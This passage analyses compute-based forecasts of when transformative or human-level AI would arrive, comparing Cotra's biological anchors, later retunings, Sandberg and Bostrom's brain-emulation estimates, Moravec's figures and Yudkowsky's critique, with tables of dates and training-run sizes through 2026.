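2025 + 2.4 × log₁₀(3 × 10³⁴ / 4 × 10²⁶) ≈ 2044

Cotra's full model gives a median of 2052 for when somebody could afford the training run. This is later than the formula's date mainly because growth in the model slows as spending and algorithms approach their limits, while the formula assumes constant growth. Epoch AI lists the model's probabilities as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra thought that possible delays and short cuts roughly cancelled out, so she rounded her forecast for transformative AI itself to 2050.

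### Retuning the model

Cotra published her model as a spreadsheet and code, so other forecasters could put in their own numbers. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn changed both the requirement and the growth rates and got a median of 2036.

His changes to the weights had little effect on the forecast. He doubled the lifetime anchor to 10%, raised the short horizon to 24%, and cut the genome anchor to 1% and evolution to 3%. The anchors below the medium horizon still had a combined weight of 35%, as in Cotra's version.

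Hobbhahn lowered the requirement much more by changing the model's speed. Cotra had assumed that the model needed ten times the brain's computing power, while Hobbhahn assumed that it needed about a third of the brain's. This cut the computation needed to run the model by 1.5 orders of magnitude and, since speed counts almost twice in training, the computation needed to train it by about 2.7. He also assumed that algorithms would halve the requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years instead of every 2 to 3.5, but that computing prices would fall slightly more slowly, halving every 2.8 years.

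The formula can approximately separate the two effects. This table uses the medium-horizon anchor, keeps Cotra's spending figures and ignores the limits on growth.

| | Growth rates of 2020 | Growth rates of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement of 2020 | 2044 | 2042 |
| Requirement of 2022 | 2037 | 2036 |

Lowering the requirement brings the date forward by six or seven years, while faster growth brings it forward by only one or two. Hobbhahn's date actually moved by sixteen years, probably because a smaller gap closes before growth has slowed much. In December 2023 he wrote that he now expected human-level AI by 2030 or earlier. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that in 2022 Cotra moved her own date to 2040.

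Other inputs made the date later. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* combines Cotra's model with predictions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants included superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost only $35 million, and spending to double every 8.4 years after that. With their inputs, the probability that the training run would be affordable by 2050 fell from just under a half to about 20%, even though they expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* identifies spending growth as the biggest source of the difference. Its author was inclined to ignore the tournament's figures because the near-term ones already looked so wrong.

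### How fast effective compute grew

Alexander tried to explain why a forecast with so many sound assumptions now looked about twenty years too late. He concluded that Cotra had predicted spending growth and the fall in computing prices fairly well, but had badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared the assumptions of Tom Davidson's 2023 model with data from Epoch AI. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson kept Cotra's method for estimating the training requirement and added the effect of AI systems doing AI research. His model divides research into many tasks. As machines take over more of them, algorithms and chips improve faster, which lets machines take over still more. This feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

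By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Each year, physical computation for the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient. The forecasts had assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 30% a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. Most of the rest seems to come from developers making training runs longer, which neither forecast included. When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030.

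Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years because researchers could work directly on a narrow test like AlexNet's, while nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

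Alexander replies that matching AlexNet was an easy problem on which researchers had already found most of the savings, and that progress on the hardest problems is faster. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that new training techniques and better data cut the computation needed to develop a model to about a third each year, so the requirement halves every seven or eight months. If Cotra had used the AlexNet rate unchanged, she would have assumed an improvement of about 70% a year, which would have removed only about a third of her error on algorithms. Most of the error therefore came from her choice of evidence rather than her caution.

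The 3.6-fold figure for the old forecasts is less certain than the 10.7-fold figure for actual growth. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which also compares Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data, gives 2.5-fold for the original assumption and 12-fold for actual growth. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 also support the lower forecast figure, since they imply 2.6-fold growth, as calculated above. But she expected faster growth before 2025, while spending climbed to $1 billion, so an average that includes those years would be higher. Alexander's article gives 3.6 as both the old forecast for effective compute and the measured growth of physical computation, so he may have confused the two.

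Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP, a little over eleven orders of magnitude less than the medium-horizon figure. The table shows how long it would take to close a gap of eleven orders of magnitude at each rate, and how that time would change if the requirement changed by five orders of magnitude.

| Growth of effective compute per year | Tenfold time (years) | Eleven orders of magnitude (years) | Five orders of magnitude (years) |
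|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 28 | 13 |
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 | 20 | 9 |
| 10.7-fold | 0.97 | 11 | 5 |
| 12-fold | 0.93 | 10 | 5 |

Starting in 2020, growth of 2.5-fold a year gives a date of 2048, fairly close to Cotra's median, and 3.6-fold gives 2040. The two measured rates give 2030 and 2031. Correcting the growth rate therefore makes the date about nine years earlier on Alexander's figures and about 17 years earlier on the other pair.

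Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. A one-year horizon is a million times as long as a 32-second one, and growth of 3.6-fold a year takes 11 years to cover those six orders of magnitude. Growth of 10.7-fold a year takes less than six. Alexander wrote that the differences between the horizons hardly register over a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude, but in 2020 the choice between a short and a long horizon affected the date slightly more than the error in growth that he blames.

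### Whether the anchors cancelled out

Alexander also defended the stranger anchors, arguing that the highest and lowest cancel out. He wrote that the model's estimates barely change if a forecaster keeps only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

The weights support his claim about the median. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors have a combined weight of 35%, as do the long-horizon and evolution anchors together with the possibility that no anchor is high enough. The medium-horizon anchor has the remaining 30% and lies between these two groups, so the median of the whole mixture must be close to that anchor's median.

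The exact size of the extreme estimates hardly affects the median. Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹, and even the molecular estimate of 10⁶⁰ would not change the median. But removing the extremes keeps the median in place only if we remove them from both sides. Without the long-horizon and evolution anchors and the 10% for larger requirements, more than half of the remaining weight would lie below the medium horizon. The median would then fall, by an amount that depends on how widely each anchor's estimates are spread.

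Some of Alexander's readers objected that two implausible estimates don't support the one between them just because they balance. They are right, because Cotra chose the weights by judgement and the symmetry follows from her choice. The outer anchors do affect the spread of dates, because they put some probability on very early and very late ones. But Alexander says the model still gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely. He quotes Hobbhahn's explanation that the model used a wide distribution for the computation required but single numbers for the growth rates. Its range of dates therefore left out any uncertainty Cotra had about algorithms.

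Errors that all the anchors share don't cancel out. The three neural-network anchors and the genome anchor together have 75% of the weight, and all four assume a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. If that figure is ten times too high, the neural-network requirements all fall by nearly two orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold annual growth, this moves the forecast date more than three years earlier.

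In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relayed reader David Schneider-Joseph's objection to that figure. Cotra had drawn on comparisons of human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, to judge how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later.

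Cotra counted algorithmic progress from 2020, so she needed an adjustment tied to that year. If the same comparisons would also have given 10¹⁶ in 2000, the method cannot show how much of the progress has already happened. Alexander raised this as an open question and asked whether everyone who had studied the report had missed it.

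## How much of each date came from the unit

Most forecasters changed several assumptions at once, so comparing their dates doesn't show how much each assumption mattered. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom dated eight requirements for brain emulation using the same $1 million budget and the same two hardware trends, one for supercomputers and one for ordinary commercial computers. Their table therefore shows how much the date changes when only the requirement or only the trend is different.

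| What the copy keeps track of | Requirement (FLOP/s) | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend | Difference (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 | 15 |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 | 23 |
| Electrical state of small sections of each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 | 35 |
| Small molecules used in metabolism | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 | 43 |
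| Proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 | 45 |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 | 48 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 | 56 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 | 90 |

Going from spiking neurons to metabolism delays the date by 25 years on the supercomputer trend and 45 years on the slower trend. Switching from the supercomputer trend to the slower one delays it by 23 years for spiking neurons and 43 years for metabolism. On these figures, the level of detail and the hardware trend affect the date about equally.

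With the study's errors corrected, spiking neurons require 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which gives a date of 2022 or 2049, and the electrical level requires 10²¹ FLOP/s, which gives 2030 or 2061. The extra electrical detail then delays the date by 7 or 13 years, half as much as in the table.

### What the two trends measure

The choice of unit affects the growth rate as well as the requirement. For ordinary computers, Sandberg and Bostrom started with instructions per second per dollar, which had grown tenfold every 5.6 years. They found that floating-point speed had grown a little more slowly than instruction speed, so they lengthened the tenfold time (D) to 6.4 years. This delayed the date for the electrical level by seven years, to 2068. When they measured floating-point speed per dollar directly, the tenfold time was 7.7 years, which would move the date to 2081.

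The growth rate also depends on the period. Over 20-year stretches of the data, instructions per dollar took from about 3.5 to 8.7 years to grow tenfold. Growth was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s, perhaps because manufacturers were selling many cheap home computers with weak processors. With the same conversion to floating-point speed, that range gives dates from 2045 to 2102 for the electrical level.

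The price class also affects growth. The time for a tenfold improvement ranged from 4.3 years for the cheapest computers to 7.1 years for the class that improved slowest.

In the supercomputer trend, performance grows tenfold every 3.7 years, a rate taken from the TOP500 lists of 1993 to 2008. Those lists don't give prices. The number of processors in each machine was growing exponentially, and more processors usually cost more, so some of the performance growth probably came from larger budgets. Sandberg and Bostrom applied this rate to a fixed budget of $1 million, which probably makes the later dates in that column too early.

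### The price of the first machine

The two trends already reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the lowest requirement in the table, 15 years apart. The difference in growth rates has had little time to affect the dates by then, so most of that gap must come from the starting machines.

The supercomputer trend starts with Roadrunner. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Roadrunner* gives the machine's best sustained speed as 1.026 petaflops, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that it cost about $100 million, so $1 million would have bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s at the same price per FLOP/s. By their formula, $1 million buys 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2015, but their table gives 2008.

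All the later dates in the column rest on the same mistaken assumption that $1 million would buy Roadrunner's full speed. Correcting it adds two orders of magnitude to the gap, which makes each date 7.4 years later. The corrected dates are 2026 for spiking neurons, 2041 for the electrical level and 2052 for metabolism. The New York Times' *Military Supercomputer Sets Record* (2008) put Roadrunner's cost at $133 million, which would add another half a year to each date.

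The error is easier to see with a larger budget. Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates if a project had $1 billion. Subtracting that from 2008 implies that $1 billion could have bought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 1997. But according to Bostrom, the US government was then paying $94 million for a machine that performed 3 × 10¹² operations per second. At that price, $1 billion would have bought about a thirtieth of the required speed.

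The 2008 date is somewhat easier to defend if the hardware is graphics processors. In a note, Sandberg and Bostrom mention a debate over whether consumer graphics processors cost about 20 cents per billion FLOP/s. At that price, $1 million would have bought 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, more than the 2008 date requires. But their appendix mentions a Sun mainframe that cost at least $496 per billion FLOP/s, so $1 million would have bought at most about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Choosing one machine over the other shifts the date by about 13 years on the faster trend and 22 on the slower one.

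With the error separated out, the gap between the two trends has three parts:

| Requirement (FLOP/s) | Roadrunner pricing error (years) | Remaining difference in starting machines (years) | Difference in growth rates (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 7.4 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 15.8 |
| 10¹⁸ | 7.4 | 3.1 | 13.3 | 23.8 |
| 10²² | 7.4 | 3.1 | 23.9 | 34.4 |
| 10²⁵ | 7.4 | 3.1 | 31.9 | 42.4 |

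Differences in the starting machines account for two thirds of the gap at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while differences in growth rates account for three quarters of it at 10²⁵ FLOP/s. After the correction, switching trends adds 16 years for spiking neurons and 35 for metabolism. Going from spiking neurons to metabolism still adds 26 or 45 years, depending on the trend, so the level of detail now matters more than the choice between these two trends.

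Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that emulation should be possible before mid-century if it needs to simulate the brain only at the electrical level. This conclusion still holds on the corrected supercomputer trend. On the ordinary computer trend, it holds only with a $1 billion budget, which brings the date forward from 2068 to 2049.

### When growth slows down

Both trends assume that computing keeps growing at the same rate for as long as necessary. The 2008 study's appendix gives reasons to doubt this. It cites a 2004 analysis by Erik DeBenedictis, who expected heat to become the main obstacle for large parallel computers. He put the limit of conventional technology at 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, and thought a dollar a year might eventually pay for 5 to 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

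At that price, $1 million a year would pay for 5 to 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If growth stopped there, a project with that budget could emulate spiking neurons, which need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by the study's original figure. It could never emulate the brain at the electrical level, which needs 10²² FLOP/s by the study's figure, more than a thousand times what the budget would buy.

Sandberg allowed for this in his 2014 simulation, which drew 100,000 scenarios with growth curves that eventually flatten. He fitted the curves to a history of computing by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, then repeated the exercise with data from the economist William Nordhaus. He also tried steady exponential growth. He drew the requirements and budgets from the same distributions each time.

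| Growth assumption | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Scenarios that never get enough hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee's data, flattening curve | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 20% |
| Nordhaus's data, flattening curve | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | none |

Replacing the data changes the median by only five years, but the medians exclude scenarios in which emulation never arrives. With Nordhaus's data, hardware never becomes good enough in just over half of the scenarios, so the median of all scenarios would be "never". The published median is 2059, but the probability of emulation by then is only about 25%.

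The two data sets describe much the same history but give very different long-run limits. Sandberg's median for computing power per dollar in 2100 is nearly eleven orders of magnitude lower with Nordhaus's data than with Koh and Magee's. With the latter alone, the 90% range for 2100 covers 37 orders of magnitude, more than the range of requirements in the 2008 study.

Assuming steady growth gives a later date because the fitted line follows the long-term average. The flattening curves can follow the faster growth after 2000 before they level off. A forecaster who removes the limit to be optimistic can therefore end up with a date 51 years later.

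The simulation may also contain a unit error. Sandberg writes that emulation would probably be infeasible if it needed more than 10²⁷ MIPS (10³³ instructions per second), which he describes as roughly the protein level. The 2008 study put that level at only 10²⁶ FLOP/s. He may have written MIPS where he meant FLOP/s, but he may also have compared requirements in FLOP/s with computing power in MIPS, which would make the brain look a million times harder to match.

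The steady-growth date suggests that the error affected the calculation. In 2007 a dollar bought about 1 MIPS, and the logarithmic midpoint of Sandberg's budget range is about $32 million. If the electrical level needs 10²² instructions per second, the gap is 8.5 orders of magnitude. For that gap to close in 2115, computing per dollar would have to take nearly 13 years to grow tenfold, much slower than anything in the 2008 data. If the level needs 10²² MIPS, the gap is 14.5 orders of magnitude and tenfold growth takes 7.4 years, which is ordinary. If the error did affect the calculation, it added about 45 years to the steady-growth date, and the shares of scenarios that never get enough hardware are also too high.

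Where neuroscience or scanning is the last obstacle, a lower computing requirement increases the number of emulated brains the same money can run at the start, but doesn't change the date. In a quarter of such scenarios, $1 million could run several billion emulated brains from the start. Sandberg was unsure how plausible these extreme cases are.

### When the unit matters more than growth

For steady growth, a simple rule shows whether the unit or the growth rate contributes more uncertainty. Write L for log₁₀(R/C₀), the gap in orders of magnitude, so that the date is T = T₀ + D × L. If the errors in L and D are independent and fairly small, their contributions combine as

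Var(T) ≈ D² · Var(L) + L² · Var(D)

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Dividing by D²L² turns the two terms on the right into squared percentage errors. With the starting machine fixed, the unit therefore matters more when the forecaster knows the gap less precisely, in percentage terms, than the growth rate.

Here are two illustrations, with uncertainties chosen for the example:

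- **A brain five orders of magnitude away.** Suppose L is 5 ± 1.5 and D is 5 ± 1 years. The gap is uncertain by 30% and the growth rate by 20%. The terms are 56 and 25, so the unit contributes about 69% of the variance. The wait is 25 years, with a standard deviation of 9.
- **A training run eleven orders of magnitude away.** Suppose L is 11 ± 2.5 and D is 1.4 ± 0.4 years. The gap is uncertain by 23% and the growth rate by 29%. The terms are 12 and 19, so growth contributes about 61%. The wait is 15 years, with a standard deviation of between 5 and 6.

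The first is much like Moravec's position in 1999, when a good personal computer was about five orders of magnitude short of his requirement. The second resembles Cotra's position in 2020. In the second, D ranges from 1.0 to 1.8 years, which covers both the measured growth of effective compute and the slower growth that Alexander said Cotra had expected.

The rule also applies to the 2008 study. Most workshop participants chose a level between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and Sandberg and Bostrom gave a 95% range of 3.5 to 8.7 years for instructions per dollar to grow tenfold. If the participants' range is also treated as a 95% range, the gap is uncertain by about 19% and the growth rate by 23%, so growth contributes about 60% of the variance. The unit mattered more in the table of dates because the two trends there differed by less than the full range of 3.5 to 8.7 years.

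The errors aren't always independent. A forecaster who switches from supercomputers to personal computers changes both C₀ and D. Forecasters may also revise one estimate when another gives an implausible date. In the first illustration, a correlation of −0.5 between L and D would cut the standard deviation from 9 years to under 7. Forecast dates can therefore look more stable than the estimates used to calculate them.

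Cotra used single numbers for her growth inputs, so her published range of dates reflects only the first term. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* gives her model's 10th percentile as 2031 and its 90th as after 2100.

The tournament forecasts instead kept Cotra's requirements and replaced her growth and spending assumptions. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the superforecasters' inputs moved the median from 2050 to about 2090. Their most aggressive inputs gave about 2065, and their most conservative gave a date after 2100. The superforecasters may not have accepted the model itself. When asked directly, they put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75%, while the model with their inputs gave about 35%.

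Much of that 40-year delay comes from the model's cap on savings from algorithms. With the superforecasters' inputs, the formula with constant growth would give about 2055 for the medium-horizon anchor. But Cotra capped the savings for that anchor at a factor of 1,000. At the superforecasters' rate, which halves the computation needed every 1.6 years, the savings reach that cap after 16 years. Progress then depends only on spending and chip prices, and the date becomes about 2080.

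Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, changed the requirement and the growth rates together. His median was 2036, and two other sets of inputs gave medians of 2032 and 2041.

### Four forecasts compared

A fair comparison needs two computing requirements and two growth rates for each forecast. Moravec's requirements are 10¹² and 10¹⁴, from scaling up the retina by neuron count or by volume. His starting machine is his $1,000 computer of 1997. Bostrom's requirements are the retina estimate and the rounded synapse count. For the 2008 study, the requirements are those for spiking neurons and for metabolism, and the starting point is Roadrunner at its correct price. Cotra's requirements are her short-horizon and long-horizon anchors, and her starting point is a $1 billion training run in 2025. Her growth rates are the one she assumed for the medium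 horizon and the faster one measured later.

The effect of price class is the number of years a thousandfold change in budget is worth.

| Forecast | Requirements compared | Tenfold times compared (years) | Unit (years) | Growth (years) | Price class (years) | Unit's share of unit and growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹² and 10¹⁴ | 3.3 and 6.7 | 7 to 13 | 13 to 20 | 10 to 20 | 37% |
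| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ | 3.3 and 5.0 | 10 to 15 | 3 to 8 | 10 to 15 | 69% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ | 3.7 and 6.4 | 26 to 45 | 13 to 32 | 11 to 19 | 61% |
| Cotra, 2020 | 10³¹ and 10³⁸ (total FLOP) | 1.0 and 2.4 | 7 to 17 | 6 to 16 | 3 to 7 | 51% |

The table gives ranges for the unit and the growth rate because the effect of each depends on the other. Starting from Bostrom's earliest date, changing only the requirement adds 10 years and changing only the growth rate adds 3, but changing both adds 18. The last column divides the extra 5 years equally between the two.

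The unit's share of each date depends on which alternatives one compares. Moravec raised his requirement only tenfold between 1988 and 1998, and using that smaller change lowers the unit's share of his date to about 21%. Using Cotra's whole range of anchors, from a human lifetime to all of evolution, raises the unit's share of her date from 51% to about 66%.

Grace (2015) used Moravec's estimate of the brain, so comparing her date with his helps check the effect of price class. Her price for computing was about three times what his trend implied, which at her growth rate should have made her date about two years later than his. But her threshold was $100 an hour, far above the hourly cost of his $1,000 machine, and she calculated that the price of enough computing to match the brain had fallen below that threshold in about 2009.

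Price class also explains most of the change in Moravec's own dates. Between the forecast he recalled making in 1974 and the one he made in 1998, the requirement rose a hundredfold and the budget fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000. At his original growth rate of tenfold every five years, the higher requirement adds 10 years and the smaller budget adds 30 or slightly more. Adding both to his first date of 1984 gives the mid-2020s, which matches his 1998 forecast without any change in the growth rate.

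## What happened when machines reached the predicted numbers

The fastest supercomputers have passed the main estimates of the brain's speed one after another since 2005. The table gives the first machine to exceed each estimate on Linpack, with an example of what AI could do that year.

| Requirement (operations per second) | Who proposed it | First machine above it | AI in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
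| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, and Bostrom's lower figure | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | Stanford's robot car drove 132 miles across a desert |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, 2005 | K computer, 2011 | IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom's higher figure | Summit, 2018 | OpenAI's GPT-1 answered questions about short passages |
| 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom, for spiking neurons | Frontier, 2022 | ChatGPT wrote essays and short programs, often with mistakes |

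Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024, and they did. But AI didn't suddenly improve when a supercomputer passed a threshold. None of the AI systems in the table ran on the supercomputer in the same row, because governments had bought those machines mainly for scientific and military simulations.

Moravec's 1988 hardware forecasts also came true. He expected a $10 million machine to reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten review of the debate over Cotra's report, dates this to 2008. It probably happened earlier, because at the price of the Roadrunner supercomputer, $10 million already bought about 10¹⁴ operations per second that year. Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10¹³ by 2030, and in 2017 NVIDIA sold a $699 graphics card that performed 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s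 on 32-bit numbers.

A machine as fast as a brain is still far too slow to train a modern AI model. Blue Gene/L reached 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on Linpack in November 2005. At that speed, it would have needed about 11 years to do the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, and about 110,000 years to train GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model of 2026.

### Training runs and Cotra's anchors

Astra's training took nearly 10²⁷ calculations, according to New York Times figures that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*. GPT-1's training took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ in 2018, about one fifty-millionth as many. The largest known training run before Astra was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

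The computation of one human childhood, 10²⁴ FLOP, was the first of Cotra's biological quantities that developers passed. Google's language model PaLM had done so by April 2022. It had 540 billion parameters and learned from 780 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token:

6 × (5.4 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The original GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Neither model came close to transformative AI. Cotra had expected this, so she had raised the lifetime anchor to 10²⁸.

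Even Astra's physical computation is only a tenth of 10²⁸ FLOP. But Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have tripled in efficiency each year since then, six years of progress multiply Astra's computation by 3⁶, or 729, to give about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute. By the same calculation, Grok 4 had passed the adjusted lifetime anchor in 2025.

The next table shows how far Astra is from each anchor. It also gives the time left to reach each one if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the measured rate, or 2.6-fold a year, the rate Cotra assumed for the medium horizon.

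| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Remaining gap (orders of magnitude) | Years at 10.7-fold | Years at 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | none | none | none |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 1.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3.6 | 3.5 | 9 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 4.6 | 4.5 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 8.1 | 8 | 20 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 11.1 | 11 | 27 |

The faster column assumes that spending keeps climbing, which becomes less plausible further down the table. Building plans for the next few years are already public. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have the capacity for more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At over 10²⁵ FLOP each, that is more than 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month, so a run of four or five months could reach 10²⁸ FLOP without better algorithms.

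Astra is still short of most of the anchors, but it scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also scores 99% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the leading models are weaker at work that calls for judgment, based on tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

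### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to study the dangers of advanced AI, thought forecasters should have foreseen that hardware parity would bring no thinking machine. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked Cotra's report and its predecessors through an invented dialogue. His argument runs roughly as follows:

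1. Brains and machines use computation so differently that equal amounts imply nothing about when AI will arrive.
2. The amount a machine needs depends on its method, and falls as methods improve.
3. Nobody knows the method in advance, so every forecast of this kind fails.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference between brains and machines with another unit, the watt. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that mistake easily because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thought that brains and chips use computation just as differently, and that forecasters miss this only because they don't understand how either one thinks.

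Alexander made a similar point with a parody in which a Victorian notices that the Moon travels through space and decides that ships will too, once they are as big as the Moon. The longest ship of 1858 measured about 200 metres, and Alexander used a deliberately rough figure of 350,000 metres for the Moon, a gap of 10.8 doublings. At 18 years per doubling, spaceships would arrive in 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. The parody uses the same arithmetic as a brain-equivalence forecast, but with an absurd unit.

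Events support Yudkowsky on the date. Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's requirement in 2005, and models that could do much skilled work came roughly twenty years later. His stronger claim, that the brain's computation carries no information at all, looks less secure. Running a model takes about two FLOPs per parameter for each token. For Kimi K3 at the speed of human speech, some 4.4 tokens a second, that gives

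2 × (2.8 × 10¹²) × 4.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

The true figure is lower, since Kimi K3 uses only some of its parameters at each step. A model that does skilled work therefore runs at about the speed Moravec estimated for the brain. This match is weak evidence, because estimates for the brain span so many orders of magnitude that some were bound to fit, and because Kimi K3 can write much faster than people talk.

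### Whether better methods upset the forecast

Cotra's model already allowed for better methods by halving the required computation every few years. Yudkowsky replied that this covers only gradual improvement. If halving accounted for all progress, he argued, researchers could have matched GPT-2, a 2019 model, with early-2017 methods and only about twice its computation. They could also have reached professional strength at Go with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. He considered both implausible because new methods make possible what old ones couldn't do with any affordable amount of computing.

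Chess offers a way to compare the contributions of hardware and software. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern program. Modern software could have won that tournament with about a fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the computation more than a thousandfold, so by that test hardware mattered more. But Christiano added that software matters far more if the target is the 2015 level of play, because Fritz can't reach it however long it runs.

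In the same discussion, Mark Xu suggested as an explanation that extra computing helps each algorithm only within a certain range. On this view, old and new algorithms perform similarly on small computers, but the new ones keep improving on large ones. If he is right, the question of how much computation a task needs has a sensible answer only for methods that still improve with that much computation. Vanessa Kosoy objected that nothing guarantees a smooth relation between computing and performance across very different algorithms.

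The relation has been fairly smooth since 2020. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective finds no change of method large enough to count as the break Yudkowsky expected. The closest came in 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering, and the length of tasks models could finish started growing faster. Yudkowsky was right that the amount of computation needed would fall, and it fell faster than Cotra assumed, but researchers could measure the fall as it happened.

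He also predicted, more specifically, that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3. This now looks wrong, because models descended from GPT-3 solve research-level mathematics problems, although he did specify the exact architecture and training methods of the time. Developers have since added long reasoning and a great deal of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

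### Whether every such forecast failed

Yudkowsky's main example was Moravec, who he said had predicted human-level AI for 2010. Several readers thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec's book *Mind Children*. Christiano pointed out that 2010 was Moravec's date for a $10 million computer with human-equivalent power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the forecasting group AI Futures Project, checked the book and found that Moravec had predicted human-equivalent power on a personal computer in about 40 years and machines surpassing people within 50, by about 2038. That forecast hasn't failed yet, and many current forecasts give earlier dates.

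Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median forecast was 32 years away. Matthew Barnett tested the rule on a collection of forecasts and found that a trend line through all of them fit the rule poorly. After he dropped every date later than 2100, the median forecast was 25 years away. People seem drawn to dates a few decades ahead. That is a reason to distrust a model with many adjustable inputs, but it doesn't show which inputs are wrong.

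Brain-speed forecasts were too early if read as dates for AI itself. A falling requirement can't be the only problem, because it would make forecasts too late. Defenders of Cotra's report said the earlier forecasters had left out training. That explanation has held up well, since the large gains of the 2020s came with larger training runs. Cotra's own date now looks too late, though, mainly because of her estimate for algorithms.

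Yudkowsky expected AI well before 2050. He reasoned that deep learning would either succeed early or be replaced by something better in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten credits him with being right about the direction, though so far the success has come from deep learning rather than a replacement.

### Karnofsky's bounds

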